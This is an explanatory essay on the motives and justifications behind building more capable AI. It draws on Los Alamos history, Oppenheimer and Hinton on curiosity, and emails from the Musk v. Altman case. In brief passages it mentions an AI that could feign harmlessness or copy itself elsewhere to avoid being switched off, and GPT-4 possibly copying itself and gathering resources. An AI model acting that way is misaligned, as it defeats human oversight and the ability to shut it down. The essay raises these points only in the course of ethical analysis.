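# Why developers pursue ever more capable AI, and whether they are justified

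## Motives, reasons and justifications for building more capable AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do things that require intelligence in people and to the field that tries to build them. A few companies now spend enormous sums on making these machines more capable, though many of the people leading this work think it could end in disaster. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that named extinction as a risk of advanced AI, and they kept building it afterward. Public argument about AI often confuses the question of why they continue with the question of whether they should.

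Capability means what an AI system can do, as distinct from how safely or usefully it does it. Frontier developers, such as the three companies just named, train the most capable AI models of their time. Most of them say they are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

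Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that AI began with the "thinking machine" as its ultimate goal, and that the early projects aimed directly at it all failed. The term "artificial general intelligence" came later. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, quotes a recollection that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term and that colleagues used it as a book title.

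AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI publicly defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses a much stricter definition, a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks as well as the top experts do and learns new ones. No single person could meet that standard. You can often guess someone's purpose from the definition they pick. A company that wants to sell labour will define AGI by the work it does, and a scientist who wants to understand minds may care more about how the system thinks.

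### From curiosity to competition

According to Aguirre, AI was largely an academic problem until about 2020, driven by curiosity about how intelligence works and a desire to create it in a new medium. When asked why they pursued it, researchers would vaguely list benefits such as new medicines and materials, but most gave little thought to either the benefits or the dangers. Private investment took off in 2018–19, overtook public investment and has far outpaced it since. AI became an engineering and product business in which researchers still matter but are no longer in charge.

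Companies publicly cite productivity and profit as reasons for their spending on AI. Aguirre adds that AGI could replace workers one for one, a motive he thinks most companies avoid mentioning in public. Wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, and a firm will pay far more to replace an employee than to give that employee a better tool. Governments talk about science and growth, and Aguirre says that in private they also talk about building AGI before a rival does. People who want superintelligence hope it will bring cures for diseases, an end to ageing, fusion power and even mind uploading. Aguirre thinks a desire for power underlies all these motives, and that each competitor is confident it would be the best one to hold that power.

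The evidence for this is uneven. On replacing workers, Aguirre can cite OpenAI's own published definition and a call for start-ups in which the investment firm Y Combinator looked forward to AI agents that "automate the work entirely". But he has only his own testimony and inference for what executives and generals say in private. His dates are also a little too neat, because companies were involved early. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010 and OpenAI's in 2015, and *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (Baum, 2017) found 45 such projects, most of them either academic or corporate. The change was probably in the scale and in who makes the decisions.

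Baum also found that academic projects tended to give the advance of knowledge as their goal, which fits Aguirre's account. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) report in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that most corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, though they presume that many seek it. An organisation's published goals are poor evidence of what motivates the people in it.

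### Motive and justification

A motive is what moves a person to act, while a justification is a reason that would make the act right, whether or not it moved anyone.

Suppose a programmer joins an AI company because it pays three times her old salary. She builds a system that spots tumours on scans, tests it thoroughly, and puts nobody at serious risk. Her motive was money, but she acted rightly. Now suppose her colleague's father is dying of a disease that a far more capable system might cure. The colleague skips the safety tests to get that system out a year sooner, exposing millions of strangers to a danger they never agreed to. Few people would fault his compassion, but skipping the tests is very likely wrong.

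Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which favour the act. Most if not all of those who now write on the subject accept this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). In the entry's example, the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce one, but a corrupt Chancellor might do so because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. Othello, by contrast, has a motive strong enough to make him kill Desdemona but no normative reason to do so, since she is innocent.

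Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that when a motive makes no difference to an act, it makes no difference to the act's morality, though it greatly affects what we should think of the agent. J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected that a rescue is surely not right if a tyrant saves his enemy from drowning so that he can torture him afterwards. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his intention as well as his motive, because the rescue is the first step of an atrocity. On this view, two companies that train and release the same model in the same way, one for profit and one to find cures, act equally well or badly.

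In practice, though, motives usually affect actions eventually. Mill himself says that a motive can indicate a bent of character from which useful or hurtful actions are likely to come. An executive who wants cures and an executive who wants market share may behave identically for years, until a safety test threatens to reduce market share. People outside the company have to trust it before then, so they have good reason to ask about its motives.

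Motives are also hard to pin down, because people can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. A developer may sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases, and give that as the reason, but do the job for the excitement. It sometimes helps to know when people began giving a reason. Engineers at AI companies who are asked why they do this work now often say that China will otherwise do it first. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began. Yudkowsky and Soares are fierce critics of the companies, and they admit that they are guessing. Even if they are right that competition with China did not bring anyone into the work, it could still justify the work.

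### Three meanings of "for its own sake"

Some people say they build AI for its own sake. Philosophers call the value a thing has as an end its final value, and the value it has as a means to something else its instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good, and the same can be done for AI. Building a stronger model is good because it may find new drugs, the drugs would be good because they would cure people, and curing people is good because they would suffer less and live longer. Eventually the only answer left is that something is just good, and everything earlier in the chain gets its value from that.

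Instrumental reasons are open to the objection that some other means might do as well. Aguirre, for example, thinks that AI tools that stay under human control could bring the benefits without AGI. This objection doesn't apply to someone who values AI as an end, but they have to say what that end is, and there are at least three candidates.

One motive is the pleasure of the work, which comes from solving puzzles and being surprised when a system does something new. This pleasure fits several items on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that might be good in themselves, such as achievement, adventure and novelty. But it is mainly good *for* the person who has it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a villain in good health, whose health is good for him even if one denies that it is a good thing. Enjoyment explains very well why researchers work weekends, but it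 does almost nothing to justify putting other people at risk when they get none of the enjoyment.

Knowledge, which is also on Frankena's list, is a better candidate because other people can share it, so a researcher can offer it to them as a reason. But knowledge can be good as an end and still matter less than people's lives, and most of what AI research might discover could still be discovered in fifty years.

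The last candidate is the existence of intelligence itself, regardless of what it does for us. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed testing such claims by imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether that would be good. In this case, the thing to imagine is a universe of brilliant machines and no people. Anyone who judges that universe good has a reason to build AI, and that reason could hold even if humans went extinct. Much depends on what the machines are like, however, since Frankena's list includes consciousness but not bare problem-solving ability.

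*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates two questions that philosophers often conflate: whether we value a thing as an end or as a means, and whether its goodness lies in the thing itself or comes from outside it. A researcher might pursue knowledge as an end and also hold that it has worth only because there are people who care about it. That researcher would find the universe of machines much less appealing.

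### Eth's seven reasons

In June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction, outsiders were asking why its signatories did not stop working on AI. Some suspected hidden motives, and others concluded that the fear could not be serious. In *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, Daniel Eth (2023) gave seven reasons why worried researchers stay in the field. He says he is neither defending nor criticising them.

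1. Their own research is not dangerous.
2. AGI will come whatever anyone does, and it is more likely to go well if they take part.
3. AGI is far enough off that they can keep working for now.
4. They are committed to science for the sake of science.
5. The benefits of AGI would outweigh even a risk of extinction.
6. Progress in AI lowers the overall risk of global catastrophe, because it reduces other dangers.
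7. AGI is worth having even if it does cause human extinction.

Most of these are beliefs which, if true, would go some way towards a justification. Only the commitment to science is plainly a motive.

Many AI researchers can claim that their own research is harmless. A commenter on Eth's post compared the term "AI researcher" to a hypothetical term, "energy researcher", that would cover both people who develop solar panels and people who extract fossil fuels. A solar engineer who warns about oil is not a hypocrite, and Eth agreed that this reasoning applies to most AI researchers. It is a much weaker defence for someone who trains the largest models at a frontier developer.

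Developers who appeal to inevitability claim both that someone else would do the work anyway and that their own involvement makes the result better. The first claim could be true without the second. The belief that AGI is far off can justify the work only for a limited time. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that expert estimates of the time to AGI had fallen within ten years from decades or centuries to single-digit years. Anyone who accepts this and justified their work in 2015 by saying AGI was far off needs a different reason now.

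The fifth and sixth reasons both weigh dangers against gains. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues on his blog that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it. He takes the danger seriously, and rejects the idea that somebody would just switch a dangerous system off, since it could pretend to be harmless or copy itself elsewhere. But his argument depends on whether such an AI is more likely to save humanity or end it, and the fact that it could do either is no evidence of which is more likely.

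It is unclear how many people hold the seventh view, and nobody in the discussion produced a count. Geoffrey Miller, replying to Eth, claimed that a significant minority of AI researchers do. When another reader asked for a source, he pointed to a few examples in Eth's essay and to people he had met on Twitter from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological growth, especially in AI. A third reader had at first thought such posts were jokes.

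The list leaves out money and status. That makes sense if it gives the reasons people would offer when challenged, since hardly anyone would cite their salary to justify risking extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares mention six- and seven-figure pay and the respect of important people, but they think this cynical explanation is overdone. They put more weight on ordinary optimism and on people not quite believing their own warnings. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds the desire for one large vision that unifies the field, and warns that communities pursuing such a vision often lose sight of what people need.

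### Four questions for each case

The cases below range from the Los Alamos physicists to the AI developers who called for a slowdown in 2026, and the same four questions apply to each.

What moved the people involved? Letters, testimony and choices that cost them something are better evidence here than mission statements.

What justification did they give? It may have changed over the years, or with the audience.

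A fair judgment of that justification depends partly on what developers could have known. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone who flips a light switch at home and, through a freak coincidence, badly burns a neighbour. Many people hesitate to say that this person ought not to have flipped the switch, because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Developers who have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

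Motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, could have distorted developers' judgement. Habit could have distorted it too, since people who hear high estimates of the chance of catastrophe from colleagues every week may stop finding them alarming. Structural engineers, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over a bridge's first fifty years, while AI researchers share personal estimates of catastrophe that tend to be in double-digit percentages. The comparison is rough, because the engineers' figure comes from calculation and measurement and the researchers' figures are mostly hunches.

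## Oppenheimer and Hinton on curiosity as a motive

Scientists sometimes explain why they work on something they think is dangerous by quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said in 1954. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of today's AI possible, used to paraphrase that line when people asked him how he could work on a technology that might be dangerous.

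Oppenheimer said this under oath, at a hearing about whether the government could trust him with secrets. He was trying to explain why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, although the remark sounds like a confession on behalf of all scientists.

### What Oppenheimer was explaining

In December 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Oppenheimer that it was about to suspend his access to secret information. Its charges covered old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. He could have given up his consulting contract quietly, but he thought that would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) contains an edited transcript of the hearing that followed.

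The dispute went back to October 1949. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but their objection, Oppenheimer told the hearing, was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer signed a milder statement, but he agreed under cross-examination, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that it too had said a super bomb should never be produced.

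President Truman went ahead anyway in January 1950. The work went badly until June 1951, when the physicist Edward Teller brought a new approach to a meeting at Princeton. Gordon Dean, then the commission's chairman, testified that everyone there was enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". The device was ready about a year later.

Oppenheimer made the famous remark on 13 April 1954, while guessing how his committee would have advised in 1949 if it had known what it learned by 1951. He said that you go ahead with something technically sweet and argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success. His example was the atomic bomb. He didn't think anybody had opposed making it, and he said the debates were about what to do with it afterwards. He could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known about the later design.

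Three days later Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, asked whether Oppenheimer's worries had grown as the hydrogen bomb became more practical. Oppenheimer said the opposite was true. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could also argue against wanting the bomb at all. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". That left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb once you had it.

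His testimony also contains a less romantic explanation. He said that if the committee had had the technical insight he gained later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of Soviet hands and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. On this account, the new design changed his advice because it was evidence that the Soviet Union would soon be able to build the weapon too, and the pleasure of the physics need not have played any part. Oppenheimer didn't separate the two explanations, and he may not have known how much each had moved him.

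He also had an interest in telling the story this way. His accusers questioned his loyalty and claimed that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. It was much safer to say that a poor design had put him off and a good one had won him over than to say that he still had moral objections. Some evidence from the time supports him. Shortly before the 1949 meeting he wrote to James Conant, a fellow committee member, that he wasn't sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. But in the same letter he called it folly to oppose exploring the weapon. And he testified that the committee's reports stopped mentioning the moral issues after Truman's decision. That was more than a year before the Princeton meeting, so deference to the president explains the silence better than curiosity does.

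So the testimony is weaker evidence about scientists in general than it seems from the quotation. But it does suggest that a person's principled objection to a technology can depend, without them quite noticing, on the technology not working very well.

### Why physicists stayed at Los Alamos

Better evidence about curiosity comes from Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left the Manhattan Project. In February 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible, and he tried to push the idea out of his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he feared that other scientists, especially German ones, might not have the same scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he began work on a bomb in Liverpool, hoping the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one.

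Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. Over dinner in March, General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Towards the end of the year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an article in the journal Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

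Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) asks why they didn't leave too. The reason he heard most often was a strong scientific curiosity about whether the theoretical predictions would come true. These colleagues felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test, the same order Oppenheimer described in 1954. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

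Rotblat is describing only the scientists with a social conscience, who felt they needed a reason to work on the bomb. Curiosity was the most common reason among them, but he says they were a minority. Most scientists, in his view, had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

He was also writing forty years later, from remembered conversations, and he gives no numbers. Once he had announced that he was leaving, the authorities forbade him to discuss the matter with anybody, so he could not ask his colleagues at the time, when their answers would have been most revealing. In his interview, he recalls colleagues feeling that, having gone so far, they would like to see whether the calculations worked in practice. That is partly curiosity, but it is also partly reluctance to abandon a nearly finished job, which people with no interest in physics feel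 too.

Oppenheimer remembered the same months differently. He told the hearing that work sped up after Germany surrendered, because everyone was "still more frantic to have the job done" so that the bomb would be available if needed. He also recalled proposing design changes that would have used the nuclear material more efficiently. A physicist who cared mainly about good design would have wanted them, but Groves turned them down because they would have delayed the bomb. The people in charge wanted a weapon in time for the war, whatever motivated individual scientists.

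Rotblat concluded from this that even pure research soon finds applications, and he wanted to choose how his own work was used. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Still, he wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a situation like the one at Los Alamos arose again.

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

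Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion, such as the test Rotblat's colleagues wanted to see, might start a reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, a theoretical physicist on the project, dismissed the idea immediately. Arthur Compton, another physicist, was alarmed. According to the writer Pearl Buck, he told Oppenheimer that work should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this happening. By her account, he thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

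Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague worked through the problem, and their written report dates from 1946. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. That energy heats the surrounding air, where more nuclei may react. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes, the region cools, and the reaction dies out.

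Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains. The safety margin shrank at very high temperatures, but reaching those would have required bombs much larger than any then under consideration.

The physicists could not entirely rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) quotes their last sentence, in which they say that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

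The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. Häggström treats it as a precedent for what AI companies do now, because the people in charge went ahead without being certain that they would not destroy everything. He compares it with OpenAI's release of GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report described the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research, but the company released it anyway.

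Häggström is right about the sentence and the order of events, but he probably makes the physicists sound more doubtful than they were. The surviving report came after the test, but they had done calculations before it, and these seem to have satisfied the people who checked them. Bethe later told a Senate committee, as Time reported, that igniting the air or the sea with atomic bombs seemed "extremely unlikely". The physicists also had a better kind of evidence than OpenAI did, because they could put a limit on the danger by assuming the worst about each quantity they didn't know. People who test an AI model can try many prompts and record what happens, but as Häggström points out, no finite number of tests covers every situation that will arise after release.

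The test went ahead because of the war, not because of curiosity. But the curious physicists stayed to watch an experiment whose worst outcome, however unlikely, would have harmed everyone.

### Hinton's account of researchers and owners

Hinton took up neural networks, programs that learn from examples and loosely imitate the connections in a brain, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in the idea. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm* (Confino, 2024) recounts how, forty years later, he and two students built a network that could identify objects in pictures, and Google bought their company for $44 million. Someone who wanted money or status would hardly have chosen that field in 1972 and stayed in it, so his career is stronger evidence of curiosity than anything he has said about himself.

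In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and the New York Times reported that he no longer used the Oppenheimer line. His view of the danger had changed because he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He said that a part of him now regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself that somebody else would have done it.

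Success affected the two men in opposite ways. Oppenheimer dropped his objection to the hydrogen bomb when he saw that it would work. When Hinton saw how well AI was working, he gave up his excuse for building it. He showed no sign of having become less curious, but curiosity stopped seeming a good enough answer when the danger, once decades away, came closer.

Hinton has since told Fortune that, across the field, short-term profits drive research for company owners, while researchers work on problems they are curious about (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He said researchers start with "little goals", such as making a computer recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, rather than with the future of humanity.

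This describes Hinton's own path well, and it explains how people can contribute to something dangerous without ever deciding to. It fits the frontier developers less well. Häggström notes that DeepMind's founders explicitly wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, so somebody who joins such a company knows what the little goals are for. Researchers can also be owners, as Hinton was when he sold his company.

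His account of the owners may also be too simple. Häggström, who admits he is speculating, suggests four reasons why the heads of AI companies continue despite the risks they have described. They think someone else would do it anyway, they want their own company to get there first for humanity's sake, they are confident they can handle the dangers, and they face short-term market pressure. Only the last reason involves profit, and none involves curiosity.

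### What stated goals can show

Hinton's impression alone can't settle a claim about thousands of researchers, but the surveys of AGI projects by Baum and by Fitzgerald and colleagues offer a partial check. The surveys distinguish humanitarian goals (benefiting humanity) from intellectual goals (advancing knowledge). The stated goals of academic projects fit what Hinton says about researchers, but most corporate projects did not list profit as a goal, which seems to contradict what he says about owners.

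It contradicts him only if companies publish their real motives. A company that wants profit can advertise a humanitarian goal to attract staff and reassure governments. A university group that wants its next grant has similar reasons to say it is pursuing knowledge. The surveys also count projects, so a small academic team carries as much weight as one of the world's largest companies.

Asking researchers individually would avoid some of these problems. An anonymous questionnaire gives people less reason to flatter their employer, and a large one would be much better evidence than Rotblat's memory of conversations at Los Alamos. But people who enjoy a problem and also believe that solving it will help humanity may honestly choose either answer, so we could not tell from their answers what they would give up for either goal. They might not know themselves, just as Oppenheimer's colleagues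 in 1949 probably did not know how much of their opposition to the hydrogen bomb depended on its clumsy design.

The most useful evidence comes from moments when one motive disappears and people have to act on the others. At Los Alamos, the fear of a German bomb disappeared in late 1944, and nearly everyone stayed. This doesn't prove that curiosity kept them there, because the war with Japan continued and they still had careers to consider. Comparable evidence about AI researchers would be who leaves when the pay falls, when the interesting problems run out, or when they come to believe that the work is dangerous. Hinton left after coming to believe it was dangerous, but he was in his seventies and had already sold his company, so he gave up less than a thirty-year-old researcher with a mortgage would have.

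### Does curiosity justify the work?

Even if Hinton is right that most researchers are simply curious, their enjoyment gives nobody else a reason to accept danger. But free inquiry can be defended on other grounds, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which questions will matter. For decades most of Hinton's field thought neural networks were a dead end, and a committee that funded only ideas that seemed promising would have stopped him.

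People who control which questions others may ask also tend to protect their own opinions. Oppenheimer's hearing is an example. The government had asked him for advice about a weapon, and four years later it included that advice in the charges against him. The historian Priscilla McMillan, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, wrote that the hearing "undermined respect for independent scientific thinking" when the country badly needed it.

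These are good arguments for letting people ask questions, do calculations and disagree with the authorities, but they don't obviously extend to building whatever the calculations allow. Oppenheimer once said of deep things in science that "they are found because it was possible to find them", and not because they are useful. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström finds the remarks similar, but Oppenheimer was talking about discovering facts, such as how nitrogen nuclei behave, which are true whether or not anyone looks into them. Altman was talking about technology, and a bomb or a language model exists only because people chose to pay for it and build it.

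Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that even the desire to know could go wrong. In the *Summa Theologiae* he contrasts studiousness, the virtue of keeping that desire in order, with curiosity, which in his vocabulary is a vice. Knowing the truth is good in itself, he says, though it can lead to harm if it makes people proud or if they use it to do wrong. The desire for it goes wrong when people

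- neglect a study that is their duty for one that is less useful,
- learn from a forbidden source, such as demons,
- study the world without regard to its proper end, which for Aquinas is God, or
- attempt questions beyond their ability and so fall into error.

Much of this depends on Aquinas's theology, but the first and last items don't. A researcher at a frontier developer has some obligation to find out whether a system is safe before other people have to live with it. If he keeps improving its abilities instead because that work is more absorbing, Aquinas would call him curious in the bad sense, even though everything he learns is true and interesting. Oppenheimer saw a similar tendency in the hydrogen bomb programme to solve the easy problems and leave the really tough ones alone. Aquinas thought studiousness also meant pushing yourself through the study you would rather avoid.

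Aquinas's complaint is about neglecting an obligation, and a graduate student with an unfashionable idea had no obligation to test it for safety. That obligation arose later, when the networks became powerful enough to hurt people. In 1972 Hinton's work could easily have looked like a distraction from more useful research, and one might argue that science needs people who ignore their assigned duties in this way.

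The distinction between learning and building has its own problems. Fermi and Rabi thought that knowing how to construct a hydrogen bomb would itself be a danger. In AI, learning and building often happen together, since the surest way to discover what a larger model can do is to train one. The developer then has a product that it can sell and others can steal. Physicists needed only equations and rough data to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers don't yet have a comparable theory for predicting what a model will do before they train it.

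Still, building involves separate decisions, and curiosity supports some of them much better than others. A researcher can study existing models, or train a new one and keep it secure without releasing it. Oppenheimer relied on this kind of separation when he said that you build the thing first and argue about its use afterwards. But when Gray asked whether he distinguished sharply between developing a weapon and committing to use it, he replied that the distinction was sharp, "but in fact we have not made it". He said his moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb developed when he realised that the country would tend to use any weapon it had. The United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test.

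The physicists had already learned from the Trinity test whether their predictions were right, so their curiosity gave them no reason to want the bombing. An AI company can likewise learn a great deal about a new model without selling it to millions of people. The company could reply that it learns more by releasing the model, and Häggström observes that users keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for months. But release makes the users and everyone around them part of the experiment, and the researchers' curiosity gives those people no reason to agree to it.

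## The founding of OpenAI and the evidence from Musk v. Altman

Much of the evidence about motives at Los Alamos comes from people explaining themselves years later. OpenAI's founders left emails, text messages and a private journal written while they were making their decisions. Many of these are public because one founder, Elon Musk, sued another, Sam Altman.

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, alleging that they took his donations to a charity and then turned the charity into a business. His claims in *Musk v. Altman* included fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose.

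This material is frank, but it is not a fair sample, because lawyers on both sides searched it for passages that would help them win. It contains evidence of four motives: fear of a rival, a wish for control, money, and a wish to benefit the public.

### Fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes both emails.

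In his email to Musk, Altman gave the claim that AI was coming anyway as a reason to start the work, not as an excuse for work he had already begun. But he was also pitching to a possible backer, and people who want money tend to choose reasons they expect the backer to like. The email is therefore better evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Musk than of Altman's own motives.

The evidence that Musk himself feared Google is stronger. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much to pay new researchers, and Musk told him to offer more. He wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that he dreaded what would happen if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He was writing privately to a colleague who needed no persuading, and he was paying for much of the project, contributing $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI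 in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

According to Fortune (2025), the founders originally planned to counter this danger by publishing OpenAI's technology so that no single company could control it. In private they were less committed to openness. Three weeks after the launch, one of Musk's correspondents warned him that giving powerful AI to everyone could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research and was one of the two students behind Hinton's picture-recognition network, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should share the benefits, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing it was still the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment, and Musk agreed.

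Openness would have made OpenAI different from Google. Publishing less for safety's sake may well be sensible, but without openness OpenAI was another organisation that might end up controlling AGI, and the public would have to trust that its founders were better people.

The emails also support Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that competition with China did not bring anyone into this work. The competitor Altman named in 2015 was Google. In the correspondence that OpenAI (2024) published in its defence, China comes up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plans for AI and called them "maybe another reason to change course". A week earlier, he and Brockman had discussed moving away from a pure nonprofit.

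### The dispute over control

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers realised they would need far more computing power than they had expected. Sutskever estimated in July that the hardware for AGI would cost somewhat less than $10 billion. That summer, by OpenAI's account, Musk and the others agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. They could not agree on who would run it.

Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares and be chief executive. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board that might grow to sixteen people, four appointed by him, and said that if all the other members were truly against the founders, the founders should probably lose. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

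OpenAI also claims that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. These claims rest on OpenAI's recollection of conversations, published while it was fighting him in court, whereas his demand for control is in his own email.

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They thought that as the company approached AGI he would probably keep his power, whatever he intended at the time.

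They also pointed out that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create. It made little sense to them to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. AIChief reported that Brockman repeated on the stand in 2026 that no one person should have full control of OpenAI.

Sutskever and Brockman also wrote to Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. They didn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

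Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The evidence that Altman wanted power is weaker than the evidence about Musk, because it consists of two colleagues being puzzled about why he wanted to be chief executive. Someone may want that job because he expects the other candidates to do it badly. In 2022 Altman told Musk that he owned no equity in OpenAI and never had. If that's right, OpenAI shares can't explain his conduct up to then. He could still have been motivated by ambition or by belief in the project, which are much harder to tell apart.

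People who fear that a rival will gain enormous power from AGI, and who trust nobody else with it, can easily come to want that power themselves and to see this as caution. Altman's first plan for governing OpenAI, which he sent Musk in June 2015, carried this risk. He proposed a board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

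The founders had a real need for capital, which counts against critics who think they wanted a company only to get rich. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In December 2018, after leaving, Musk told the others to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". Microsoft later invested billions, expecting a return.

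OpenAI needed billions only because its founders had decided to compete with Google to build AGI. A nonprofit that studied the safety of other people's systems would have cost far less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a laboratory that published its work but couldn't compete might make matters worse, because Google could copy its advances for free. This is a good argument against staying small and open while trying to lead, but a laboratory could respond to it either by raising the money or by no longer trying to lead. The published emails contain little discussion of the second option.

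### Brockman's journal and the billion dollars

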